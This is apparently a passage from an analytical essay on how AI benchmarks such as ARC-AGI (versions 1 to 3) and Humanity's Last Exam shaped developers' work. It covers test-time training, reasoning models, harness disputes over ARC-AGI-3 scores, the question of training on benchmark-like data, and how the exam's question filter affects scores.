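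By the end of 2023, after two more contests, the record had risen only to 33%. Chollet and Knoop concluded that progress towards general intelligence had stalled. The record may also have risen slowly because the best-funded developers were ignoring the test.

Progress was much faster once the ARC Prize began. The best score rose from 34% to 46% in three months, according to ARC Prize's *3-Month Update* (2024), and reached 55.5% by the end of the contest in November. MindsAI, the team that scored 55.5%, had held the record of 33% the year before. Its 22-point gain is hard to attribute to the newest language models because it used a model from the T5 family, which dates from 2019. Improvements in language models might still explain part of the overall rise. MindsAI chose not to publish its code, so first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%.

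Both teams relied on test-time training, which MindsAI's Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman had begun using on the puzzles in 2023. Developers first train a language model on many grid puzzles. For each new puzzle, a program hides the output of one demonstration, trains the model to predict it from the others, and repeats this for every demonstration. The program also trains the model on rotated, mirrored and recoloured copies. The model then answers the test, and the program restores the original model before the next puzzle. Chollet and colleagues report that without this extra training, no model that predicted the output grid directly scored above 11%.

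Ryan Greenblatt, another entrant, had GPT-4o write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the demonstrations. He solved 43% of the semi-private puzzles, on a separate leaderboard that allowed internet access. Program search and direct prediction tended to solve different puzzles, so the top teams combined them. But one entrant reached 40% with the old kind of program search, only about 14 points behind the best of the new methods.

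For the 2025 contest, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, whose rules often require several steps in sequence. People need about 300 seconds for one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for an earlier one, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winning team, NVARC from the chip company Nvidia, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on large numbers of generated puzzles and then used test-time training.

Some of the more original work won prizes for papers instead. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner, the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters. It starts with a rough answer and revises it up to 16 times, updating a separate set of working notes before each revision. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which won third prize, has 76,000 parameters and no prior training. For each puzzle, it trains a new network for about 20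 minutes to find the shortest description of the demonstrations. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set.

Entrants were still making progress in 2026. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, report 56.67% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a newer open model on contest hardware. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, report 31.53% from combining the 2025 winner with a program search that uses no neural network. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* lists 2026 as the last year of its official ARC-AGI-2 contest.

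### How far the contests redirected effort

Developers have little commercial reason to build programs for these puzzles, so the benchmark is the best explanation for most of this work. The number of teams is weaker evidence of its influence. The prize money was over 50 times as large in 2024 as in 2020, but only 57% more teams took part, and the number of teams hardly changed the next year. The contests ran on Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests of all kinds, and many entrants would probably have spent the time on another contest otherwise.

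The reaction of start-ups is stronger evidence that ARC-AGI redirected research, because a company with investors gives up more by changing its plans than a hobbyist does by entering a contest. Chollet and Knoop had expected academics and independent researchers to respond, but were surprised that well-funded companies changed their plans to work on the puzzles. They knew of at least seven organisations with more than $1 million in funding that were trying to solve ARC-AGI, and named four: Basis AI, Tufa Labs, Agemo and Symbolica. This is the organisers' own account, and some of these companies may already have been working on similar ideas.

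It is less clear that the contests redirected researchers towards what the founders wanted. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists the assumptions that had made the puzzles interesting to her: a solver should need little or no training on such puzzles, only a few demonstrations, and little computing power. The best entries of 2024 broke all of these by training on greatly enlarged sets of puzzles, multiplying the demonstrations and producing many candidate answers. One dataset added 400,000 puzzles to Chollet's 1,000.

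Mitchell's objection is strong, because training on huge numbers of similar puzzles is a way to buy skill in Chollet's sense. Such training can also take little compute. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a network with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data for about four hours, solved 76% of the public evaluation puzzles. The network scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. However, test-time training fits the founders' request for systems that learn during the test, and it could be useful for other problems. The contests seem to have produced some new methods, along with a good deal of work that helps only with coloured grids.

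### What the leading developers reported

Commercial models did badly at first. On the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, GPT-4o scored 5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14% and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, 18%. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its successor, o3, at an event where ARC Prize presented these results:

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
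| Lower computing power | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| Higher computing power | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

In each setting, o3 tried a puzzle several times and submitted its most common answer. The costs come from *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), whose figures ARC Prize has revised as OpenAI's prices changed. The cost is uncertain even for the cheaper setting, which another ARC Prize page lists at $200 per puzzle. People charged about $5 to solve a puzzle.

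OpenAI disclosed that it had trained this version of o3 on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles, but gave no further details. Chollet had published the puzzles for this purpose, and contest entrants used them too. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so outsiders couldn't tell how much it had helped, or how o3 would have done if the format had been new to it.

OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025. It scored 60.8% on ARC-AGI-1 at its highest setting, for about $0.50 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. It scored 6.5% on ARC-AGI-2, where none of the commercial systems in that comparison reached 10%.

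In 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI scores in their model cards, so the benchmark became a common target for leading developers about five years after Chollet published it. Claude Opus 4 had the best ARC-AGI-2 score in the mid-2025 comparison, at 8.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% later that year, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% by February 2026, according to Vahdati and colleagues. A harness from the company Poetiq also raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, but increased the cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle.

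Gemini 3 Deep Think cost $13.62 per puzzle, almost 70 times the 2025 contest winner's $0.20. Leading developers and contest entrants were therefore solving rather different problems. Developers could use very large models and pay for long reasoning, while entrants had to run their systems on a few graphics processors.

ARC Prize often gives human performance on ARC-AGI-2 as 100%, because at least two people solved each puzzle it kept. But the people it tested scored 60% on average, so Gemini 3 Deep Think did better than a typical person, though at greater cost.

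### Whether ARC-AGI caused the turn to test-time reasoning

By mid-2025, every major developer was using test-time reasoning, in which a model writes long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. The order of events might suggest that the ARC Prize contributed to this. In June 2024, its founders called for systems that could learn at test time. OpenAI released o1-preview in September, and o3 made its large gain on ARC-AGI-1 in December.

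But three months is too little time to conceive and build a model like o1, and the ideas behind it were older. In 2021, OpenAI was training models to check solutions to school mathematics problems. *ARC-AGI-3* itself dates chain-of-thought prompting to 2022. ARC Prize points out that in June 2023, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind hinted that his company was working on a kind of search similar to the one Chollet suspects o3 uses. Google's headline MMLU score for Gemini Ultra in December 2023 used 32 chains of thought per question.

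Developers had good reasons to pursue this method even without ARC-AGI. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check a final answer or run a program, which makes it easy to reward a model for correct reasoning. Customers also wanted better coding tools. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with search, solved Mathematical Olympiad problems at silver-medal level in July 2024, only a month after the ARC Prize began. OpenAI presented o1 mainly with results in mathematics, programming contests and science.

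The scores of o1-preview suggest that OpenAI didn't develop its reasoning method for ARC-AGI, though the benchmark had existed since 2019 and could have influenced researchers long before there was a large prize. On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, o1-preview solved 21%, the same share as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model. A method developed for these puzzles would probably have done better. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, scored only 15.8%, so a developer could evidently build a reasoning model without doing well on ARC-AGI.

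OpenAI clearly prepared o3 for the test, since it trained the model on 300 puzzles. It also chose to have ARC Prize run an expensive version with 1,024 attempts per puzzle. This is reasonable evidence that the benchmark affected how OpenAI tuned and presented a model, but not that OpenAI developed test-time reasoning because of ARC-AGI. For that, the benchmark would have had to influence decisions made well before o1.

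The benchmark's makers mostly claim only that it detected the arrival of this kind of reasoning, not that it caused it. *ARC-AGI-3* says that ARC-AGI-1 was at the time "the only benchmark to precisely identify" that arrival, and it describes signalling and measuring the advance as the main achievement of the first two versions.

Some evidence supports this claim. Scores on MMLU rose as models grew larger, but scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely rose until models began to reason at length. Even in 2025, Grok 3 scored 5.5% and Llama 4 Maverick 4.4%, about the same as GPT-4o. A researcher looking only at ARC-AGI-1 would have seen that o3 differed in some important way from earlier models.

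The words "only" and "precisely" are harder to defend. When OpenAI announced o3, it also reported a large gain on FrontierMath, a set of difficult unpublished mathematics problems. ARC-AGI-1 also gave a fairly weak signal when reasoning models first appeared. On the 100 semi-private puzzles, o1-preview scored 4 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the standard error of that difference was about 5 points. The signal became strong only with o3, which had been trained on the benchmark's training puzzles and used a great deal of computing power.

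Without ARC-AGI, AI companies would almost certainly have turned to test-time reasoning at about the same time, because o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had shown its value in mathematics and programming, where the companies had more to gain. The o3 result may still have persuaded other companies to invest in reasoning sooner, as AlexNet's result on ImageNet persuaded researchers to use neural networks.

Test-time training was the method that the ARC Prize did most to spread. At the end of 2024, the prize's organisers expected commercial systems to adopt it, or something like it, from 2026. Meanwhile, the leading companies had settled instead on long chains of reasoning, which, unlike test-time training, require no changes to the model's weights during use.

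### Puzzle data in the leading models

Later models offer better evidence that leading developers redirected their efforts, because these models seem to have learned a good deal about ARC-AGI during training. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent the puzzles as grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours. The model still wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, matching the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers.

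This is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the model had picked two different colours at random from the ten, it would have had a 1 in 90 chance of matching both numbers (1/10 × 1/9), and there was no reason for it to treat the numbers as colours. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data was well represented in the model.

But the example shows only that the model knew the format. The public puzzles, and papers and code about them, had been online for years, so Google could have collected the colour code along with ordinary web pages. Chollet and Knoop say they cannot measure how much such knowledge raised the scores.

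ARC Prize also suspects a more thorough kind of preparation. Keeping the test puzzles secret stops a developer from training on their answers, but it doesn't stop the developer from producing similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could work:

1. A model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. It tries to solve them, and a program checks the answers.
3. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeats the process.

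A developer could make millions of puzzles this way. In some, the solver might have to keep the smaller of two shapes, and in others, paint the largest shape in the colour of the border. For a model trained on both kinds, the puzzle worked through above would be fairly routine, even though it was not in the training data. If the hidden puzzles are similar enough to the public ones, most of them will closely resemble puzzles in the training data, and the model will need little of the ability to adapt that Chollet wanted to measure.

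Contest entrants openly used generated puzzles, but adding more doesn't always improve scores. Nguyen and Trinh continued training NVARC's model on 1,920 real puzzles and raised its average score on the semi-private set from 28.96% to 31.72%. None of the versions they trained on generated puzzles, including one that used all 95,993 in their collection, scored higher than the version trained on real ones. NVARC had already trained the original model on millions of generated examples, which may have left little to gain from more. The new puzzles also differed from the public evaluation set in that the output grid had the same shape as the input in only 10% of cases, compared with 70% in the public set.

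Chollet and Knoop believe that the leading models have become fitted to both versions of the benchmark "accidentally or intentionally, although we cannot determine which". How much ARC-AGI influenced developers depends on which it was. If a company deliberately generated millions of grid puzzles for training, the benchmark redirected its effort, since customers have no use for that training. But the effort would have gone into raising a score, the opposite of what the founders wanted. If the puzzles came in with other web data, the company may not have changed its plans.

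Scores on ARC-AGI-2 can't show how much of the gain on ARC-AGI-1 came from general skill, because ARC-AGI-2 is harder by design. Vahdati and colleagues report that every type of system scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2, and infer a fundamental weakness in combining rules. Some of the drop must come from the harder puzzles, since people's average score was also lower, at 60% compared with 77%.

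A better check would vary the puzzle while keeping the difficulty the same. Mitchell proposes testing whether a system that solves one puzzle can also solve variations on it and use the same concept elsewhere. *PotARCin* (2026) similarly examines whether a model that has inferred a rule in an ARC-AGI-1 task can reuse it in closely related tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* recommends that future benchmarks make their hidden tasks different in kind from anything the makers publish, so that practicing on the public examples helps less.

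## ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to a disputed 99.9% in six months

In March 2026, ARC Prize moved from static puzzles to small video games that come without instructions. By then the best models were solving most of the older puzzles, and the organisers suspected that training on similar puzzles had helped. A model now had to explore, remember what it had found and work out how to win. Commercial agents need some of the same abilities, so ARC-AGI-3's influence on developers' aims is harder to judge than that of the older coloured-grid puzzles.

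### How the games work

Each game, which ARC Prize calls an environment, appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, though not every game offers all of these. ARC Prize tells AI models only that they are playing a game, that the goal is to win, and how to submit a move. The models have to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

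Every game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures so that knowledge of a language or culture wouldn't help. They also tested each level with random moves, aiming for these to succeed at most 1 time in 10,000, with some leniency for the first level.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but as with ARC-AGI-2, this means only that at least two people solved each one. Ten members of the public tried each game, usually for up to 20 minutes. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human score, but an average well below 100% is likely because ARC Prize required only two people to solve each game.

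### Scoring by the number of moves

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, in keeping with Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by number of actions and uses the count of someone near the middle as the human baseline. A model loses no points for reasoning between moves, however long it takes.

If people need h actions for a level and the model needs a, the level score is

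S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the formula for a game with five levels, in which level 1 has a weight of 1 and level 5 a weight of 5:

game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + 3 × S₃ + 4 × S₄ + 5 × S₅) / 15

Here is an invented example of a model that completes three levels and then gets stuck:

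| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 30 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 40 | Not reached | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 3.42 out of 15, so the model scored 22.8% on this game despite completing 60% of the levels. Perfect play on those three levels would have earned only 6/15, or 40%, because the rules limit a game's score to the weight of the completed levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

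To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. This has little effect on its score, since finishing the level at that point would earn only (1/5)², or 4%, of the level's points.

The formula makes early scores lower than a simple count of completed levels would. On the 55 games that ARC Prize uses to rank commercial models, a model could score 0.5% by completing the first level of about four games as efficiently as people do, and no other levels.

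### How the designers kept the private games unfamiliar

ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. ARC-AGI-3 reverses the balance, with 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for the contest. The private games are harder, and most of their rules don't appear in the public games, so practice on imitations of the public ones should help less.

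The designers also tried to make each game different from the rest. They checked whether one program could solve two games while being no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined, which would suggest the games had too much in common. They kept the games' descriptive names secret and published only four-character codes, because a name might give away the goal.

ARC Prize doesn't rank models by their scores on the public games. To show how little such a score can mean, it released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

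ARC Prize also refused at first to allow special harnesses on its official leaderboard, partly because of an experiment with researchers at Duke University. The researchers designed a harness around three public games, and ARC Prize then tested it on the rest of the public set. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but the score on another stayed at 0%. ARC Prize concluded that performance on familiar games did not carry over to unfamiliar ones. But neither of these two games was among the three the Duke team had worked with, so the example shows that the harness helped with one unfamiliar game and not another, which is a weaker objection to harnesses.

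### The scores from March to September

Every leading model scored below 1% at launch. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. At that time, models were measured against the second-best of the ten human testers. In April, ARC Prize revised the scores using the easier baseline described above, which put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. An easier baseline can only raise a score, so ARC Prize must have changed something else too.

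ARC Prize then reviewed recordings of later models' games to see what had gone wrong. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the most common problem was noticing a real effect, such as a key that rotated an object, but misunderstanding how the game as a whole worked.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% (as revised in April) |
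| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 held the record of 1.5% before GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Claude Opus 5 then solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as people. Models had still completely solved only six of the 25 public games by then, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

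At its best settings, GPT-6 Astra was better than most human testers. In one run with the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### What a model may remember between moves

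The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from how much of its reasoning the model could keep. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, which the user normally doesn't see, and then writes a reply. ARC Prize's original harness kept the reply in the record for the next move but discarded the reasoning.

Suppose a model reasons that the blue block is a door, that the red key opens it, and that it should therefore go left, but replies only "left". Its next turn's input includes the move but not the reasoning behind it, so the model has to work out the game again. It can avoid this by writing its plan in the reply, but it has to do so unprompted.

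When the record of moves exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 grids. In one public game, people need around 50 actions for the sixth level, so a model's first moves on that level could be deleted before it finished.

In July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, OpenAI tried two settings from its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the record from one move to the next. Compaction summarises the record when it gets too long, instead of deleting the oldest part. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI found that the model spent less time on each move because it no longer had to reinterpret the game each time.

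Headlines compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI had used the easier public games. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the semi-private games was 59% of its score on the public ones. If the same ratio held with the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, below Claude Opus 5's score. This estimate is rough because better memory might help more in harder games.

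In a response quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge about the benchmark format". But he allowed general settings that a company had developed for other purposes and offered to every customer using its API, which lets other software use a model. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but thought this was acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize may also have disadvantaged OpenAI earlier by using an older type of connection that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

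When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike and keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own methods for keeping reasoning and condensing the record. ARC Prize ran the model with six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
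|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 99.9% score is the highest of six similar results, so the last point or two may be luck. With the Provider Adapter, extra reasoning made almost no difference. With the Standard harness, it usually helped a lot, but the model did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does all its thinking in the reply, which the harness keeps.

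News reports often compare GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage did this, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison. The Standard result is better for comparing models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter result is arguably better for comparing a model with people, because human testers also remembered what they had been thinking. OpenAI's settings can't explain all the improvement, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with them on the easier games, while GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without them on the harder ones.

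### Whether developers prepared for the games

Chollet's rule covers the harness but not the training, so a company could train a model on thousands of similar games, test it with ordinary settings and still comply. ARC Prize says it wants to discount such gains, but it can't inspect a commercial model's training data.

ARC Prize attributed Claude Opus 5's gain to better logical reasoning, which helped the model explore and plan in unfamiliar games. As evidence, it noted that the model had translated games into algebra and written its own equations for reflections. ARC Prize has studied the recordings more closely than anyone else, but a model could also have learned these habits by practicing on similar puzzles.

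The Decoder considers practice on similar games plausible because Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public. Workers could have labelled useful moves and mistakes in such games, and Anthropic could have used reinforcement learning to reward exploration. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. The timing is weak evidence, however, because the format had been public for longer than The Decoder suggests. ARC Prize released three games in a preview contest in July 2025 and announced in November that five leading AI laboratories were sponsoring the benchmark's development. Companies could therefore also have prepared some of the models that scored under 1%.

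Preparing for the games is also harder than preparing for grid puzzles. ARC Prize's designers often found thinking of a new game harder than programming it, and they tested 414 candidates and kept 135. A company could still produce many simple imitations, but they would cover less of what the private games require.

A test called Witness offers a partial check. Like ARC-AGI-3, it consists of interactive puzzle games, but its creator, Guanghan Ning, keeps it private, so developers are unlikely to have trained on its games. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with the open model Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, although it led Anthropic's Fable models by about 10 points on ARC-AGI-3. It also improved on Claude Opus 4.8 by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

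In one Witness game with common puzzle rules, Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Claude Opus 4.8. Ning thought these results were consistent with the model having trained on puzzle games of this type, though he acknowledged that Witness couldn't identify the training data.

Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that a game with familiar rules may not test how a model handles anything new, and that one poor result could be an exception. Claude Opus 4.8 had also beaten Claude Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Claude Opus 5 had improved across Witness, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

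The two gains are hard to compare because ARC-AGI-3's scoring squares efficiency. A model that halves its actions on every level it completes can quadruple its score without solving anything new. On a test with a simpler scoring rule, the same improvement might produce only a modest gain. This probably explains only part of the difference, since ARC Prize found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. Most of the gain must then have come from understanding more games. The Decoder gives neither the number of games in Witness nor Claude Opus 4.8's overall score, so it isn't possible to calculate how much of the gain carried over.

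Witness therefore gives some reason to suspect that Anthropic prepared for this type of game, but it is one person's test, and Kamradt's objections are reasonable. His organisation, ARC Prize, isn't neutral either. It takes money from leading laboratories, and OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes his praise of the model. Still, ARC Prize has published results that embarrassed those companies, and it declined to call GPT-6 Astra an artificial general intelligence.

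### The 2026 contest and plans for a successor

ARC Prize again ran a contest for small teams that publish their code, this time with $2 million in prizes. The results came out on 4 December, according to Daniel Gerer's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), a press release for one of the prizewinners. The ARC-AGI-3 contest drew 4,923 teams, more than three times as many as the previous year's ARC-AGI-2 contest. Yi-Chia Chen, working with Simon Frieder, came second, 1.40 points behind the winner and 11.86 points ahead of a team from Nvidia. Chen also won the last ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, and four teams passed 85%, which nobody had reached before.

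Start-ups also kept working on the benchmark, including Tufa Labs and Symbolica, which Chollet and Knoop had said were trying to solve the earlier puzzles. Tufa Labs won the 2025 preview contest with a score of 12.58%, using a small neural network that predicted which actions would change the screen. It also took first place in a round that ended in June 2026, with what ARC Prize (2026) describes as a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python code. Symbolica built a harness in which one model delegates parts of a game to others. Customers have no use for programs that play these games, so ARC-AGI-3 very likely redirected these companies' work.

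Leading developers made ARC-AGI-3 a target much faster than they had ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI was publicly disputing its score four months after the launch and used the benchmark as a headline result in September. It was no longer a headline result by November, when it was not among the benchmarks that thezvi listed from the GPT-6.2 launch.

ARC Prize plans yearly releases up to a fifth version, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). It does not seem to have formally launched the fourth by early December 2026. After GPT-6 Astra's result, ARC Prize said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI systems can improve themselves. It conceded that its games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world.

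### What commercial agents already needed

Memory over long tasks was a commercial goal before ARC-AGI-3 existed. Customers give coding agents jobs that take hours, and an agent that forgets why it changed a file will repeat its mistakes. OpenAI says it trains its models to keep their private reasoning and to continue from a summary when a conversation gets too long, and that ChatGPT and Codex work the same way. These two features made the largest visible difference to its ARC-AGI-3 scores. ARC Prize changed how it tested models because of the dispute, but there is no sign that OpenAI invented the features in response to it.

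Exploration is a less clear case. Anthropic was already offering a model that could operate a computer in October 2024, nine months before the preview games came out. An agent in unfamiliar software has to try buttons and see what they do, like a player in ARC-AGI-3. But a customer usually tells the agent what to achieve, while a player has to discover the goal. Customers also care more about time and cost than about the number of clicks, except where a wrong click could do damage. If the benchmark gave leading developers any new aims, they were probably to have models work out unstated goals and use as few actions as possible.

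The way GPT-6 Astra played suggests that skills from other work helped it. It kept notes in its own compact code, recording where objects were and which moves should follow. In a separate test where it could run programs, it wrote different tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others to fight and to predict the guards' movements. Companies have trained models intensively to write software, and a model that can describe a game in code can use that training to plan its moves. But training on similar games could have taught it the same approach, so its notes don't rule out targeting.

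OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra five weeks after its post about the harness. That was too little time to develop a new model in response to the dispute, but enough to adjust one near the end of training. OpenAI could also have started preparing earlier, because it had known the format for more than a year. Without ARC-AGI-3, leading developers would most likely have built agents with similar memory and planning at about the same time, because their coding and computer-use products needed both. They might have put less work into puzzle games, but the public evidence doesn't show how much work they actually did on them.

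## Humanity's Last Exam: a harder exam for a goal developers already had

Humanity's Last Exam returned to MMLU's format of written questions with short, fixed answers. Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's lead author, was also a senior author of the new exam. He and his colleagues proposed it because the best models were scoring over 90% on MMLU. OpenAI cited a score on the new exam ten days after its release, too soon for the published exam to have shaped the product OpenAI was launching.

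### How the makers built the exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI created the exam. Reuters reported their plan on 16 September 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes an open call for questions with $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. People whose questions were accepted could also become co-authors of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

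Each question had to be original and hard to look up, with one short answer that a program could check. One question asks how many paired tendons a small oval bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another gives a verse of Psalm 104 in Hebrew and asks for all the closed syllables, based on recent research on a medieval pronunciation tradition. About 14% of the questions include an image and 24% are multiple-choice. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, according to the University of Sydney (2026).

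Before contributors could submit a question, a program tried it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on two more OpenAI models if the question had no image. If the question required a free-form answer, every model had to get it wrong. If it was multiple-choice, at most one model could get it right, since that might be a lucky guess. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

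People with graduate degrees then reviewed the questions. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the company found these reviewers on Outlier, its platform for hiring specialists. In the first round, one to three reviewers scored each question and suggested improvements. In the second, the organisers and the most thorough reviewers chose the best questions. Reviewers didn't have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

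The January 2025 version had 3,000 questions, according to Phan and colleagues. The makers then offered rewards for reports of errors and removed questions that were easy to look up. To find these, they picked out questions that a model answered correctly only with web search, and checked each one by hand. They replaced some of the deleted questions from a reserve and fixed the total at 2,500 on 3 April 2025. They also kept a private set of questions to check whether developers were fitting their models to the public ones.

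### What the filter does to the scores

About 19% of the attempts produced a question that passed the filter. In most of the others, at least one model answered correctly, so the first scores would have been much higher if the makers had kept every question. The percentage is approximate because contributors could revise a question and try again.

The models used to filter the questions would score zero on the free-answer ones if they always gave the same answers. Their answers vary, so GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

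The filter could also make a different model look better than it is. Suppose two models each answer 60% of a large pool of questions correctly, and the makers keep only the questions that the first one fails. The first model would score near zero. If the second model's mistakes were unrelated to the first's, it would still score 60%.

This effect seems to have been small here. DeepSeek-R1, which wasn't part of the filter, scored 8.5% on the questions without images, and o1, which was, scored 7.8%. Each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Models of the same generation apparently failed many of the same questions. Later gains therefore probably reflect better models, although they started near zero because of the filter.

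The filter also affects the exam's second measure, calibration, which compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. Phan and colleagues asked each model how confident it was in every answer, and found calibration errors above 70% for all of them. They took this as a sign that the models were hallucinating, or making up answers. But suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 90% confident about each of 100 questions and gets 90 right. If the exam's makers keep only the ten it got wrong, the model will appear 90% confident and always wrong. The models may well have been overconfident, but the filter inflates the measured error.

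### From deep research to Claude Mythos

OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025 and reported that it scored 26.6% on the exam. OpenAI said the gains were largest in chemistry, the humanities and social sciences, and mathematics, according to Fortune (2025). Less than two weeks later, the search company Perplexity reported a score of 21.1% for its own research agent.

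Later scores come from Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*. Zoom, the video-meeting company, collected the results from developers' own announcements and last updated the list on 23 July 2026. These are some of the main launches, with scores on all the questions:

| Date | System | Score with tools |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI deep research | 26.6% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy (xAI) | 44.4% |
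| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 45.8% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 50.0% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 53.1% |
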